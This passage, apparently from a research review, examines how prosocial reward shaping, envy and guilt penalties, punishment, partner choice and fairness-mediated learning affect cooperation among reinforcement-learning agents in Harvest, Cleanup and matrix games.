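The one-in-five result comes from punishment. The envious agent gets no bonus for leaving apples to regrow, and the four selfish learners don't copy anyone. An agent that merely held back would leave more apples for the others to take. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues also tested envy in a small game where two agents sat in separate rooms and one began with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer agent's remaining apples, but it didn't receive any of them. Envious agents learned to press the button, and selfish ones did not. The one-in-five result therefore isn't evidence that adding one generous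 agent to a Harvest group would have the same effect.

The fines also destroyed reward, so total reward rose much less than the number of apples eaten, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues call the outcome grossly inefficient. Each fine destroys 51 points, so twenty fines in an episode cancel the reward from 1,020 apples. The beam has only one strength, so a fined agent loses 50 points whether it leads by four apples or forty. Envious agents can also fine the wrong agents, because an efficient harvester that spares every endangered patch may still be ahead.

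The one-in-five ratio doesn't generalize to groups of other sizes. In their seven-player version of the game, Willis and colleagues added selfish learners one at a time. With two to four agents, outcomes stayed good in all five training runs, so those groups needed no altered agents. Larger groups collapsed. An agent that eats an apple keeps the whole reward but shares the loss from slower regrowth with everyone else, so its share of the loss shrinks as the group grows. However, these agents had started out alone and may have carried sustainable habits into the small groups.

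An experiment by Demir and colleagues unintentionally produced evidence for the same conclusion. Envy penalties led the five low earners in their ten-player Harvest to stop moving, and the five high earners then harvested sustainably. Halving the number of harvesters protected the apples but left the agents that stopped worse off.

### Punishing at a lower cost

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a punisher called APC that matches the fine to the offence and stops fining agents that don't respond. Each APC agent has two parts besides the network that chooses its moves.

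The first part identifies defection, using a separate network that learns which actions by another agent would reduce the punisher's own reward most. The network assigns a probability to each possible action, and an action counts as defection if its probability is higher than one divided by the number of possible actions. The fine grows with that probability. In a public goods game with partial contributions, an agent that contributed nothing received the full fine, one that contributed 0.1 received 79% of it, and one that contributed 0.2 received 70%. Full contributors were not fined.

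The second part determines whether to punish at all. It divides time into windows and checks whether the target defected less often after earlier fines. The probability of punishing starts at 1 and falls as the fraction of windows in which fining made no difference rises. An agent that always defects therefore receives many fines at first and fewer later.

The fines are also small. In a two-player game where a coin is worth 1 point, a full fine takes 1.1 points from both the target and the punisher. This destroys far less reward than a fine in Harvest, but the punisher gives up much more for each point it takes away, so it loses more by fining an agent that will never change.

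Tang and colleagues calculate how large a fine must be to deter defection in a five-player public goods game. Contributing 1 point returns 0.6 to the contributor, a net loss of 0.4, so if all four other agents fine a defector, each fine must exceed 0.1. In training, a fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation only if the punisher's cost was no more than 0.4, while a fine of 0.3 or more did so at every cost tested.

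The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many punishers a mixed group needs, which Tang and colleagues do not calculate. In theory, one punisher is enough if its fine exceeds 0.4, and three are enough at 0.2 each. But in training, the four fines had to add up to between 0.8 and 1.2 before cooperation was reliable. At the fine of 0.7 they used in this game, two punishers might therefore be a safer estimate than one. A lone punisher would also have no reason to contribute, since nobody would fine it.

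The main APC experiments used groups of only APC agents in four games with two to twelve players, none of them Harvest or Cleanup. APC groups did best in all four. Removing the trained defection network sharply worsened the results. In the twelve-player foraging game, for example, the total fell from 439 to 61. Punishing every detected defection instead of adapting the probability of punishment made almost no difference, because once agents had learned to avoid fines, there were few defections to punish.

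The adaptive probability mattered when an APC agent faced fixed opponents. Against one that always defected, the version without it kept fining to no effect, while the full version fined less. Tang and colleagues also placed an APC agent with ordinary selfish learners in the public goods game and in a stag hunt. Fining declined in both games because the selfish learners moved towards cooperation. These experiments are the closest the study comes to a mixed group, but they did not vary the number of punishers.

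It is uncertain how much the method would reduce waste in Harvest. The reported totals leave out fines and the cost of fining, so they don't show how much reward the adaptive rule saves. The defection network also learns from the punisher's reward at the current step, but over-harvesting does most of its harm later. This may be less of a problem than it appears, because APC groups learned to avoid lasting damage in the foraging game, where some agents could pick forbidden berries and permanently cut the value of ordinary berries from 3 points to 1.

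A formula makes APC agents punish, so they do not learn whether punishing increases their reward. In this respect they resemble committed cooperators. Two other methods instead gave agents extra reward for punishing, and both did badly. With one of them, the two agents in the coin game ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. Envious agents avoid that particular failure because fining an agent that is already behind them does not reduce their envy.

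### Why guilt needs a majority in Cleanup

When all five agents in Cleanup had a guilt penalty, the group found a solution in which two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. The group earned a high total reward and did not then lose it to fines. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues write in one passage that guilty agents must make up a large proportion of the group, and in another that the whole group must be guilty.

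Guilt penalizes an agent for earning more than others, so it is weakest when nobody is cleaning, which is when the group most needs a cleaner. If a guilty agent joins four selfish learners who all stay in the orchard, it earns about as much as they do. It therefore incurs no penalty and has no more reason to clean than they do. The penalty appears only after another agent has started cleaning and fallen behind.

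An appendix to the paper puts this into a formula for the short-term payoffs in a large group. Let harvesting pay d and cleaning pay c, which is lower, and let q be the fraction of the group that cleans. A harvester is then ahead of the average by q(d − c). With a guilt weight of β, its training reward is

d − βq(d − c),

which falls below c once q exceeds 1/β. (The appendix uses α for guilt, but the main text uses β.) With a weight of 2, cleaning becomes the better choice for a guilty agent once half the group cleans. With a weight of 1.25, it takes 80%.

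The formula also implies a minimum share of guilty agents, although the paper doesn't derive it. A selfish harvester always receives d, so it never has a short-term reason to clean. If only guilty agents clean, q can't exceed their share of the group, f. Guilt can therefore sustain cleaning only if f is greater than 1/β, which is impossible if the guilt weight β is 1 or less. The experiments use a weight of only 0.05, but temporal smoothing repeats the penalty at every step. For an agent that stays ahead, a weight of 0.05 would act like a weight above 1 if the smoothing factor γλ were greater than 0.95.

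This model describes only how cleaning starts. Past the threshold, every guilty agent in the model would clean, whereas the trained groups settled on two cleaners and three harvesters.

Envy did not help in Cleanup, where fining a harvester doesn't make cleaning more attractive. An envious agent that cleans collects less reward than the harvesters and is penalized for the gap. It can close the gap if it stops cleaning, because the orchard then produces less for everyone.

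Guilt has little effect in Harvest because it gives an unclear signal there. In Cleanup, cleaning the river produces apples for the agents that are behind, so guilty agents soon learn that cleaning reduces their penalty. In Harvest, an agent may be ahead only because it was next to a full patch. Its penalty changes quickly with the arrangement of the apples, whether or not it harvests with restraint.

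What the agents learn first also matters. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues argue that guilt can take hold in Cleanup because several agents learn to cooperate early, and that policing can take hold in Harvest because the agents first learn to over-harvest, so an envious agent has over-harvesters to fine.

### When the penalty arrives

Both altered rewards might work only by changing which outcomes the agents prefer. To test whether timing also matters, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup and the envy penalty in Harvest, the two combinations that had worked best. The benefit disappeared in both games.

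This fits their argument that inequity penalties give early warning of harm that comes much later. If the envy penalty comes late, the agent may fine another agent that has since begun to harvest carefully.

The test does not establish why the rewards work, because delaying any reward makes it harder to learn from. But it suggests that an altered reward comparing everyone's totals at the end of an episode may fail to change what the agents learn, even if it expresses the same concern for others as one that compares them at every step.

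### Populations with different orientations

McKee and colleagues studied larger populations and gave every agent a social value orientation. They trained 30 agents at a time and drew five at random for each episode, so each agent's partners kept changing. For each game they trained 80 mixed populations and twelve uniform ones, in which all agents shared a target angle of 0°, 45° or 90°. In the mixed populations, the average target ranged from 15° to 75° and the standard deviation from 5.6° to 11.3°.

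The table gives the mean total reward at the end of training, with the standard deviation between populations in brackets. An equality score of 1 means all agents earned the same, and a score near 0 means one agent earned everything.

| Target angles | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (102) | 0.90 | −10 (12) | 0.16 |
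| All 45° | 666 (52) | 0.97 | 1 (2) | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 (248) | 0.29 | 564 (235) | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553 (575) | 0.90 | 0 (6) | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 659 (107) | 0.94 | 2 (2) | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (236) | 0.95 | 6 (7) | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 (122) | 0.91 | 319 (335) | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (233) | 0.76 | 1,939 (561) | 0.87 |

These totals appear to cover all 30 agents, judging by the median rewards that McKee and colleagues report separately. If so, the best Cleanup populations earned about 65 apples per agent per episode.

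In HarvestPatch the mixed populations improved gradually as the average angle rose. In Cleanup they earned almost nothing up to 45° and then improved sharply. At 60° the standard deviation was larger than the mean, probably because some populations learned to keep the river clean while others still earned almost nothing.

The rules of the games explain part of the difference. An agent that spares the last apple in a patch may save that patch even if others strip theirs, so restraint by only some agents can still help. In Cleanup, the river starts too dirty for apples to grow, and a little cleaning may produce no apples before waste builds up again.

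The altered reward probably explains the rest. Agents with a 45° target meet it whenever their rewards are equal, even if they all earn very little. Agents with a higher target incur a penalty even when everyone earns the same. With the weight used in Cleanup and angles in radians, an agent with a 75° target loses about 0.05 points per step when rewards are equal, or roughly 50 points over an episode. It can reduce that loss by cleaning so that others eat more. A whole group cannot reach the target, because each agent's partners would have to earn almost four times as much as the agent does. Rewards in the 75° Cleanup populations were nearly equal, so most agents ended up far from their targets while still working towards them.

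The study never put a few strongly prosocial agents among selfish ones, so the jump between 45° and 75° is not evidence of a tipping point in the number of prosocial agents. With an average of 75° and the widest spread tested, fewer than one agent in 200 would have had a target below 45°, so the populations that solved Cleanup contained practically no selfish learners. An average of 60° could also come from 20 altruists with a 90° target and 10 selfish learners, but the results don't show whether such a population would earn 319, nothing, or more than any in the table. They suggest that concern for others must be strong and widespread in Cleanup, and that a little more of it can make a large difference, but they don't show how many prosocial agents a group of selfish learners would need.

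### Givers and takers

The altruistic populations earned high total rewards, but individual agents' rewards were very unequal. In HarvestPatch their equality score was 0.29, the same as if about 9 of the 30 agents shared all the reward equally and the other 21 earned nothing. In Cleanup the score was 0.41, which corresponds to about 12 agents sharing all the reward equally.

Most of the population become givers and a minority become takers, even though every agent has the same altered reward. The split arises because all of them, including the takers, would prefer to let others have the apples. If all five agents in a group clean or hold back, the apples stay uneaten and nobody's reward rises. Once one agent starts eating, the others can meet their targets by leaving the apples to it, so they have little reason to learn to harvest.

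These roles work poorly when group membership changes because, as McKee and colleagues note, such specialists behave the same way however much the group's composition changes. If 9 of 30 agents are takers, about one in seven random groups of five will have no takers and will leave most of its apples on the ground. The same split would do less harm in a fixed group of five, because the same givers and takers would always be together.

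Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, found the same division in Cleanup when they trained seven agents on the group's total reward. Only two learned to harvest. The others cleaned or did nothing, and the group ate about 40 apples per episode.

Xu and colleagues then replaced the total with the sum of the logarithms of the agents' expected rewards. With logarithms, raising one agent's reward from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another's from 100 to 200, so the group gains most by helping whoever has least. All seven agents learned to harvest, and the group ate about 120 apples. Xu and colleagues also varied how much weight each agent gave the others' logarithms relative to its own. A weight of 0.7 worked best with their more stable learning method. Equal weights did worst, and performance also dropped at 0.2. Episodes lasted only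 100 steps and training was short, so the total-reward groups may have had too little time to learn. Because all seven agents used the same weight, the study compares kinds of concern for others but doesn't test the effect of a minority that has it.

McKee and colleagues argue that diversity also prevents the split. In a mixed population, agents with lower targets are more willing to eat and those with higher targets are more willing to give, so their rewards help assign the roles. They examined one successful population in each game, with an average target of 75°. In Cleanup, each extra degree in an agent's target was associated with about 1.7 more units of waste removed per episode, and agents with higher targets were more likely to leave for the river while they could still see apples. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets ate fewer endangered apples and kept further away from one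 another.

The evidence that diversity itself raises rewards is weaker. The mixed populations had higher median rewards than the uniform ones, 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. But a third of the uniform populations were entirely selfish and another third entirely altruistic, and none had a target of 60° or 75°. The best mixed populations therefore differed from every uniform one in their average as well as their diversity. The two kinds shared only one average, 45°, and the differences there were small. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread went with a higher median in HarvestPatch when the average was high, but McKee and colleagues found no significant effect like this in Cleanup. The obvious comparison would be with a uniform population at 75°, which might do just as well as the mixed ones.

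A division of labour can also appear without altruism. Guo, Fang and colleagues measured how widely teams of language-model agents shared the cleaning in Cleanup. For nearly every model, fewer agents did most of the cleaning in later trials, while the rest relied on them and harvested. The agents saw only their own apple rewards and may have underestimated how much those rewards depended on the cleaners. An observer who saw only the team's total reward could not tell such a team from one whose cleaners prefer to clean because their reward was altered.

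*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) compares altruism with a preference for fairness in Harvest. Stronger altruism removed the loss in performance, while a preference for fairness only reduced it. The fairness result agrees with the weak effect of guilt in the 2018 experiments. However, the comparison is uneven because the altruism test used pairs and the fairness test used groups of five. Pairs face an easier dilemma, as the small selfish groups in Commons Harvest showed.

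### What selfish learners do when their partners differ

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) tested how a selfish learner responds to a mixture of selfish and prosocial partners, which none of the SVO populations tests. It used two-player versions of the stag hunt, chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. Players walked around a map collecting green resources, which stood for cooperation, and red ones, which stood for defection. When one player hit the other with a beam, both received payoffs based on the mix of resources each was carrying. They could meet many times in an episode.

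The researchers first trained four agents together, with orientations of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. Each agent was trained on its own reward times the cosine of its angle plus its partner's reward times the sine, a simpler formula than McKee and colleagues used. An angle of 45° weights the two rewards equally, and a negative angle means the agent gains when its partner loses. In all three games, the agents with higher angles carried more green resources. Four selfish agents trained in the same way behaved alike.

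Madhushani and colleagues then froze the four agents and trained a new selfish learner against them. What it learned depended on the game:

| Game | Trained with four selfish partners | Trained with the mixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Always defects | Tends to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors |
| Chicken | Cooperates some of the time, whatever the partner does | Tends to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors |
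| Prisoner's dilemma | Always defects | Always defects |

The stag hunt result affects the headcounts calculated earlier, which assume that a selfish learner picks one action for everyone it might meet. In this stag hunt, a learner gets 4 if both players cooperate, 0 if it cooperates alone and 2 if it defects, so it would need at least half its partners to cooperate before it did the same. A learner that can recognise what its current partner is doing doesn't need cooperators to be that common. It can cooperate with the few it meets and defect against everyone else, if it met enough cooperators in training to learn the difference.

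Training with mixed partners gave selfish learners little benefit against unfamiliar opponents. Madhushani and colleagues scored the learners on a scale from 0 to 1. In the stag hunt, the learner trained with mixed partners scored 0.88 and the one trained with selfish partners scored 0.86. In chicken, the learner trained with mixed partners did worse, scoring 0.70 compared with 0.75, partly because most of the test opponents tended to defect.

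They repeated the exercise in a five-player game about mushrooms, where some kinds reward the agent that eats them and others reward the rest of the group. Agents with higher orientations ate more of the kinds that help others. A selfish learner trained with them scored 0.62 against new groups, about the same as one trained with selfish partners, which scored 0.61. When the learners also trained against earlier, less skilled versions of their partners, the first scored 0.76 and the one with selfish partners scored 0.85.

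In the prisoner's dilemma, the prosocial partners gave the selfish learner no reason to cooperate. Some agents in the mixed group had learned to cooperate whatever their partner did, others had learned to defect whatever their partner did, and defecting earns more reward against both. Because the players met repeatedly, partners that cooperated only with cooperators could have given the selfish learner a reason to cooperate, but altering the agents' rewards did not lead any of the four to behave that way.

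## Whether selfish learners copy prosocial agents or exploit them

When some agents in a group start to cooperate more, a selfish learner can *copy* them by cooperating more itself, *exploit* them by defecting more, or be *indifferent* and behave as before.

Selfish learners may come to copy prosocial agents in two ways. An independent learner cooperates more once cooperating brings it more reward. An imitator copies agents that earn more than it does, so it copies cooperators only while they earn more. Neither happens in the middle range of the running stag hunt example, where hunters earn less than foragers and a forager would lose by joining them.

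Whether an independent learner copies prosocial agents or exploits them depends on its *gain from cooperating*, which is what it earns by cooperating minus what it would earn by defecting, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed. The table uses the payoffs from the first section.

| Game | Gain if partner defects | Gain if partner cooperates | Response to more cooperation | Selfish learner's payoff beside a committed cooperator | Committed cooperator's payoff |
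|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | −2 | 1 | Copies | 2 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −2 | −1 | Indifferent | 3 | −1 |
| Hawk-dove | 2 | −1 | Exploits | 3 | 1 |

Other agents' cooperation can lead a selfish learner to cooperate only if it raises the learner's own gain from cooperating and that gain ends up above zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, others' cooperation raises the gain from −2 to −1, so the learner still does better by defecting. In hawk-dove it lowers the gain, which is why committed cooperators displace ordinary ones. It also lowered the gain for the human players of Cleanup described earlier, who benefited from cleaning when nobody else cleaned but lost by it when everyone else did.

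Earnings alone don't show whether a selfish learner is exploiting prosocial agents or is indifferent to them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish learner that defects earns 3 against a committed cooperator and 1 against another defector, so it can earn more without changing its behavior. Telling exploitation from indifference requires comparing how often selfish learners cooperate with and without the prosocial agents. Indifferent learners cooperate as often as before, so adding prosocial agents raises the group's overall cooperation. If the learners instead exploit the prosocial agents by cooperating less, they cancel some or all of that increase.

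The table describes a single round. If agents meet again or choose their partners, cooperating now can bring more cooperation later, which adds to the gain.

### Selfish learners among eight other kinds of agent

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) contains the most detailed test of how selfish learners respond to different prosocial agents. In its prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 4. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own payoff in that round by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, whatever the partner does. A selfish learner has a reason to cooperate only if doing so increases its payoff in later rounds.

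Each population had 16 agents and trained for 30,000 episodes. In every episode, each agent saw every other agent's last action, picked a partner and played one round with it. While playing, it saw only its partner's last action. An agent that others picked played additional rounds. The results are averages over 20 runs.

The populations drew on nine kinds of agent:

| Agent | Training reward for one round |
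|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner that last cooperated, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 if both earn the same, 0 if only one cooperates |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Anti-utilitarian | Minus the sum of both payoffs |
| Malicious deontological | 5 for defecting against a partner that last cooperated, otherwise 0 |
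| Inequality | 1 if only one cooperates, 0 if both earn the same |
| Aggression | 5 for defecting, otherwise 0 |

The utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness rewards come from the earlier stag hunt experiment, and the last four rewards in the table reverse them.

Tennant and colleagues trained nine populations. Each had eight agents of one kind and one agent of each of the other kinds, so all but one population had a single selfish learner.

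Cooperation was most common in populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority, where about 70% of agents cooperated by the end. In populations with a deontological majority, about 60% did. The share was lower with an equality majority and lowest with an anti-utilitarian majority.

The selfish learners, by contrast, ended up cooperating only slightly more than 5% of the time in most populations, which the paper treats as the chance level. (Agents acted at random in 5% of rounds, but only half of those actions would be cooperative, so chance alone explains only about 2.5%.) The population with a utilitarian majority was one of the most cooperative, but the majority had little lasting influence on its selfish member, which cooperated more at first and then fell to 10% in the second half of training. Among equality agents, the selfish learner cooperated nearly 40% of the time.

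The agents' rewards may explain this difference. Cooperating raises a pair's total payoff by 2 whatever the partner does, so utilitarian agents learn to cooperate with everyone, and a selfish learner can defect against them and still get their cooperation. An equality agent earns its reward by matching its partner's action. If a partner's last action is a good guide to its next one, the equality agent does best by copying that last action. A selfish learner that cooperates would then get cooperation in return. Tennant and colleagues explain the result more simply, saying that the equality agents cooperated about 40% of the time and the selfish learner came to do the same. But that frequency alone gives a selfish learner no reason to cooperate, because defecting earns 1 more in any single round.

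Partner choice should also have given the selfish learners a reason to cooperate. Suppose a defector plays only the round in which it picks its partner in each episode, always picks a cooperator, and earns 4. A cooperator earns 3 when it picks another cooperator and 3 more each time another cooperator picks it, so it earns more than the defector if it is picked more than once every three episodes. The selfish learners may have missed this benefit because the training procedure averaged an agent's rewards over the rounds it played in an episode instead of adding them up.

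Deontological agents had the lowest game payoffs of all nine kinds. They learned very early to cooperate almost every time, but where they formed the majority, they mostly picked anti-utilitarian and aggression agents as partners, and those agents defected against them. They picked defectors because they are penalized for defecting against a partner that last cooperated, which they sometimes do by accident because they act at random 5% of the time. A partner that last defected is therefore the safest choice, and the deontological reward doesn't count the game payoffs they lose by choosing one.

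In the population with a selfish majority, one agent often defected while the other cooperated. The selfish learners often picked utilitarian agents, probably because those agents cooperated even with defectors. Most other kinds picked selfish learners about as often as they picked anyone else, so the selfish learners lost few partners by defecting. Across the populations, the prosocial kinds generally earned less from the game than the selfish and antisocial ones.

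The majority was always half the population, so the study doesn't show how the selfish learners' response changes with the prosocial share. Every population also contained antisocial agents, which exploited the same cooperators and may have affected what the selfish learner learned.

### Households that trade favours

Selfish agents can also exploit others where an agent gives up nothing by cooperating. Brooks, Powers and Borg (2020), in *A mechanism to promote social behaviour in household load balancing*, simulated 96 households that share a limited electricity supply. Each household requests four one-hour slots a day to run its appliances. At most 16 households can use the same slot, so there are exactly enough slots for everyone, but not always at the times they want.

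Households start each day with random slots and then swap them. Selfish households accept a swap only if it gives them a slot they asked for. Social households also accept swaps that help the other household and leave them no better or worse off. A household's satisfaction is the fraction of its requested slots that it ends up with.

An entirely social population reached the best possible average, about 0.91, on the first day if the rules allowed enough swaps, but an entirely selfish population did not reach it. In half-social, half-selfish populations, the selfish households did better than they would have among themselves and the social households did worse, because only the social ones helped without benefiting immediately.

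Brooks and colleagues then let households imitate one another. At the end of each day, some or all households each compared their satisfaction with that of another household chosen at random. If the other was more satisfied, they switched to its strategy with a probability equal to the difference. Neither strategy died out within 500 days, and the population often stayed close to an even split. When half the households made a comparison each day and the rules allowed more than 150 rounds of swaps, the population began to shift towards selfishness.

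This reversed when social households tracked favours and did them only for households that had earlier accepted one of their own requests. The selfish households became less satisfied than the social ones, and imitation almost eliminated them.

This protection slowed the system. A social population that tracked favours took about 100 days to approach the best average satisfaction, because its members refused to help until they owed a favour. Over short periods, or with few swaps a day, mixed populations did better without tracking, even though selfish households remained. Even in long runs, tracking raised average satisfaction only slightly. The households also faced an easier problem than agents in a prisoner's dilemma, where each favour reduces the giver's own payoff.

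### Choosing partners

Partner choice can protect cooperators if they avoid defectors. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) used the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs and a similar selection procedure, but made every agent selfish. The agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped when partners were assigned at random, but when they could choose partners, after about 15,000 episodes most rounds ended in mutual cooperation.

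The agents learned to exploit cooperators before they learned to reciprocate. For about 2,500 episodes, nearly all of them defected because they had not yet learned to choose partners. They then learned to pick agents that had just cooperated and defect against them. From about episode 5,000, agents learned to defect against partners that had exploited others, and exploitation became less profitable. By episode 10,000, about 90% of the agents that others picked had cooperated in their previous round. Most agents now played *tit-for-tat*, cooperating with a partner that last cooperated and defecting against one that last defected.

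The outcome depended on how often agents tried random actions. More exploration sped up the early phases but lowered cooperation at the end. With too little exploration, the agents failed to reach cooperation even after twice as many episodes.

Partner choice also requires a public record of behaviour, and a short record can make agents that punish defectors look like defectors themselves. In this experiment the record held only each agent's last action, so others were less likely to pick an agent that had just defected to punish a defector. Agents that always cooperated avoided this problem and, at one stage of training, earned the most, although they relied on the tit-for-tat agents to limit defection.

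The selfish majority studied by Tennant and colleagues mostly defected, even though agents could choose their partners and had twice as many episodes to learn. One possible reason is that the population always contained agents whose rewards favoured cooperating with defectors. An exploited selfish learner can learn to retaliate, but utilitarian and kindness agents have no reason to, so defecting against them keeps earning a high reward. Adding unconditionally prosocial agents could therefore delay cooperation that selfish learners would have reached without them. Neither study tests this explanation.

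### Conditional cooperation

Agents that can't choose who they interact with can still make their cooperation depend on what the other agent does. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) studies a class of such strategies called *partners*. A partner strategy is never the first to defect, and its opponent earns the most by always cooperating. This holds even if the opponent remembers more rounds than the partner does.

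In the game used by Tennant and colleagues, a selfish learner's incentive to cooperate depends on whether its partner reciprocates. Suppose the same two agents play again after each round with probability δ, and one of them plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round. A selfish learner that always cooperates earns 3 every round. One that always defects earns 4 once and 1 in each later round. If δ is above 1/3, always cooperating earns more in total than either always defecting or alternating between defection and cooperation. Against an agent that cooperates unconditionally, defecting earns more at any value of δ.

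A fixed prosocial weight doesn't produce conditional cooperation in a single round of this game. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff and raises its partner's by the same amounts as in Willis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, so an agent prefers to cooperate with everyone if its weight is above 1/4 and with no one if it is lower. This fits the earlier result that agents with different social value orientations learned to cooperate always or never, but not to reciprocate.

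McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, designed an objective that does lead to conditional cooperation. Two players meet for many rounds, and each has a strategy that gives its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. Now and then a player considers a small random change to its strategy and adopts it if it improves the player's objective. A selfish learner looks only at its own payoff. The alternative, *fairness-mediated team learning*, sometimes looks at the pair's total and sometimes at the gap between the two payoffs. The probability of looking at the total is

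e^(−gap² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. With σ = 0.1, a learner looks at the total 61% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and only 1% of the time when it is 0.3.

In the main test, cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 2. Two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of 100,000 runs. When a fairness-mediated learner replaced one of them, most runs ended in mutual cooperation.

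In runs that start with both players always defecting, their payoffs are equal at first, so the fairness-mediated learner tries to raise the total payoff and begins to cooperate occasionally. If the selfish partner exploits this, their payoffs diverge and the fairness-mediated learner favours changes that close the gap, which limits how far it will cooperate with a defector. Over time it reaches a strategy that rewards cooperation, and the selfish partner then earns more by cooperating too.

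Both parts of the objective are necessary. A learner that maximized only the total payoff learned to cooperate unconditionally while its selfish partner defected, and one that minimized only the payoff gap ended up with equal but low payoffs.

Conditional cooperation is less robust to mistakes, since one accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players starts a cycle of retaliation. It also works best in pairs. McAvoy and colleagues point out that an agent in a larger group can withhold cooperation only from everyone at once, which harms cooperators along with the defector. The fairness-mediated learner also has to judge how changing its strategy would affect both players' payoffs, which is harder in a game like Harvest.

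### Punishment

A fine can target the defector instead of harming everyone. In the game Tennant and colleagues used, defecting earns an extra 1 point per round, so an average fine of more than 1 point per defection would make cooperating the better choice, even if nobody else cooperates.

The main drawback of fining is that it destroys reward, and in Harvest it destroyed a large amount. Punishment also raises a *second-order free-rider problem*, in which agents cooperate but leave the punishing to others. In the partner-choice experiment, the agents that always cooperated did this by leaving retaliation to the tit-for-tat agents.

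Partner choice may help solve this problem. According to *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), competition for partners can give agents an incentive to punish justly, because their reputation affects who chooses them. This works only if other agents can tell just punishment from ordinary defection. A record of one action wasn't enough in the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, where agents that retaliated lost partners.

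### Capping the prosocial weight at 0.5

Peysakhovich and Lerer's cap on the prosocial weight protects the pair's total reward, but it doesn't protect the prosocial agent from exploitation. Selfish learners exploited both the utilitarian agents and the learner that used only this total, all of which had a weight of exactly 0.5.

A lower cap on the weight would not have made these agents more selective about whom they cooperate with. In the game used by Tennant and colleagues, a weight below 1/4 would stop a defector from exploiting the agent, but in a single round the agent would also have no reason to cooperate with a cooperator.

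The cap also rules out cooperation in games that need a higher weight, such as the four-player public goods game and, by the earlier estimates, the seven-player versions of Harvest and Cleanup.

### Whether prosocial rewards survive when agents can switch

All these defences assume that the prosocial agents keep their altered reward. But if agents or their designers switch to whichever reward helps agents earn the most in the game, a prosocial reward lasts only if agents trained on it earn at least as much as selfish ones.

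In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents displace agents that always cooperate, whether the cooperators are rare or common. If cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, a cooperator earns −1 against a defector, while two defectors earn 0 each. A selfish newcomer in a population of cooperators earns 2, while the cooperators earn 1 with each other.

Fairness-mediated learners can do better. McAvoy and colleagues modelled a large population in which fairness-mediated and selfish learners met in random pairs, and the more successful rule spread. In the same prisoner's dilemma, the result depended on how many chances players had to revise their strategies before the model compared their payoffs:

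- With fewer than about 20 revisions, selfish learning took over.
- Between about 20 and 60, either rule could win, depending on how common it was at the start.
- Beyond about 60, fairness-mediated learning took over, even when only a small fraction of the population used it at the start.

In a mixed pair, the selfish learner always earned at least as much as its fairness-mediated partner. Fairness-mediated learning still spread because it earned more against a selfish learner than selfish learners earned against each other. A designer who compares only the two agents in a mixed pair would therefore see no reason to prefer the fairness-mediated one. The designer would have to compare mixed pairs with selfish pairs, after enough training, to see its advantage.

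With enough revisions, fairness-mediated learning also displaced selfish learning in the stag hunt and in hawk-dove games where mutual cooperation pays more than taking turns. Selfish learning could survive in hawk-dove games where taking turns pays more, and in the *hero game*, where both players do better if they choose different actions but disagree about who should choose which. Pairs of selfish learners tended to reach a high total payoff in these games, though they often split it unequally. Fairness-mediated learners made the split more equal, but this gave them no advantage because selection in the model depended only on average payoffs.

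In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) ran a harder test by letting the altered reward evolve in five-player games of Cleanup and Harvest, with players drawn from a population of 50. Each agent learned from its own reward plus an extra term, calculated by a small neural network from all five players' recent rewards. From time to time, they replaced less successful reward networks with slightly changed copies of more successful ones.

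When each agent had its own reward network and was selected for its own return with random partners, the networks tended to become selfish. In Cleanup, these groups did no better than groups without altered rewards, which earned almost nothing. In Harvest, they did only moderately better. This is the clearest case of selection removing altruism. With random partners, selfish agents benefit from a cleaner's work as often as altruistic ones do, but only the cleaner loses time it could spend collecting apples.

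Wang and colleagues found two ways to prevent this. The first was to group agents that had recently been similarly cooperative, so that cooperators mostly helped one another. They measured cooperation in Cleanup by the time an agent had spent cleaning, and in Harvest by how far its return fell below the average. Groups with evolving rewards then did very well. Grouping had no benefit without altered rewards, so the agents needed both. The method depends on a reliable measure of cooperation, and the Harvest measure would count an agent as cooperative if it was just bad at finding apples.

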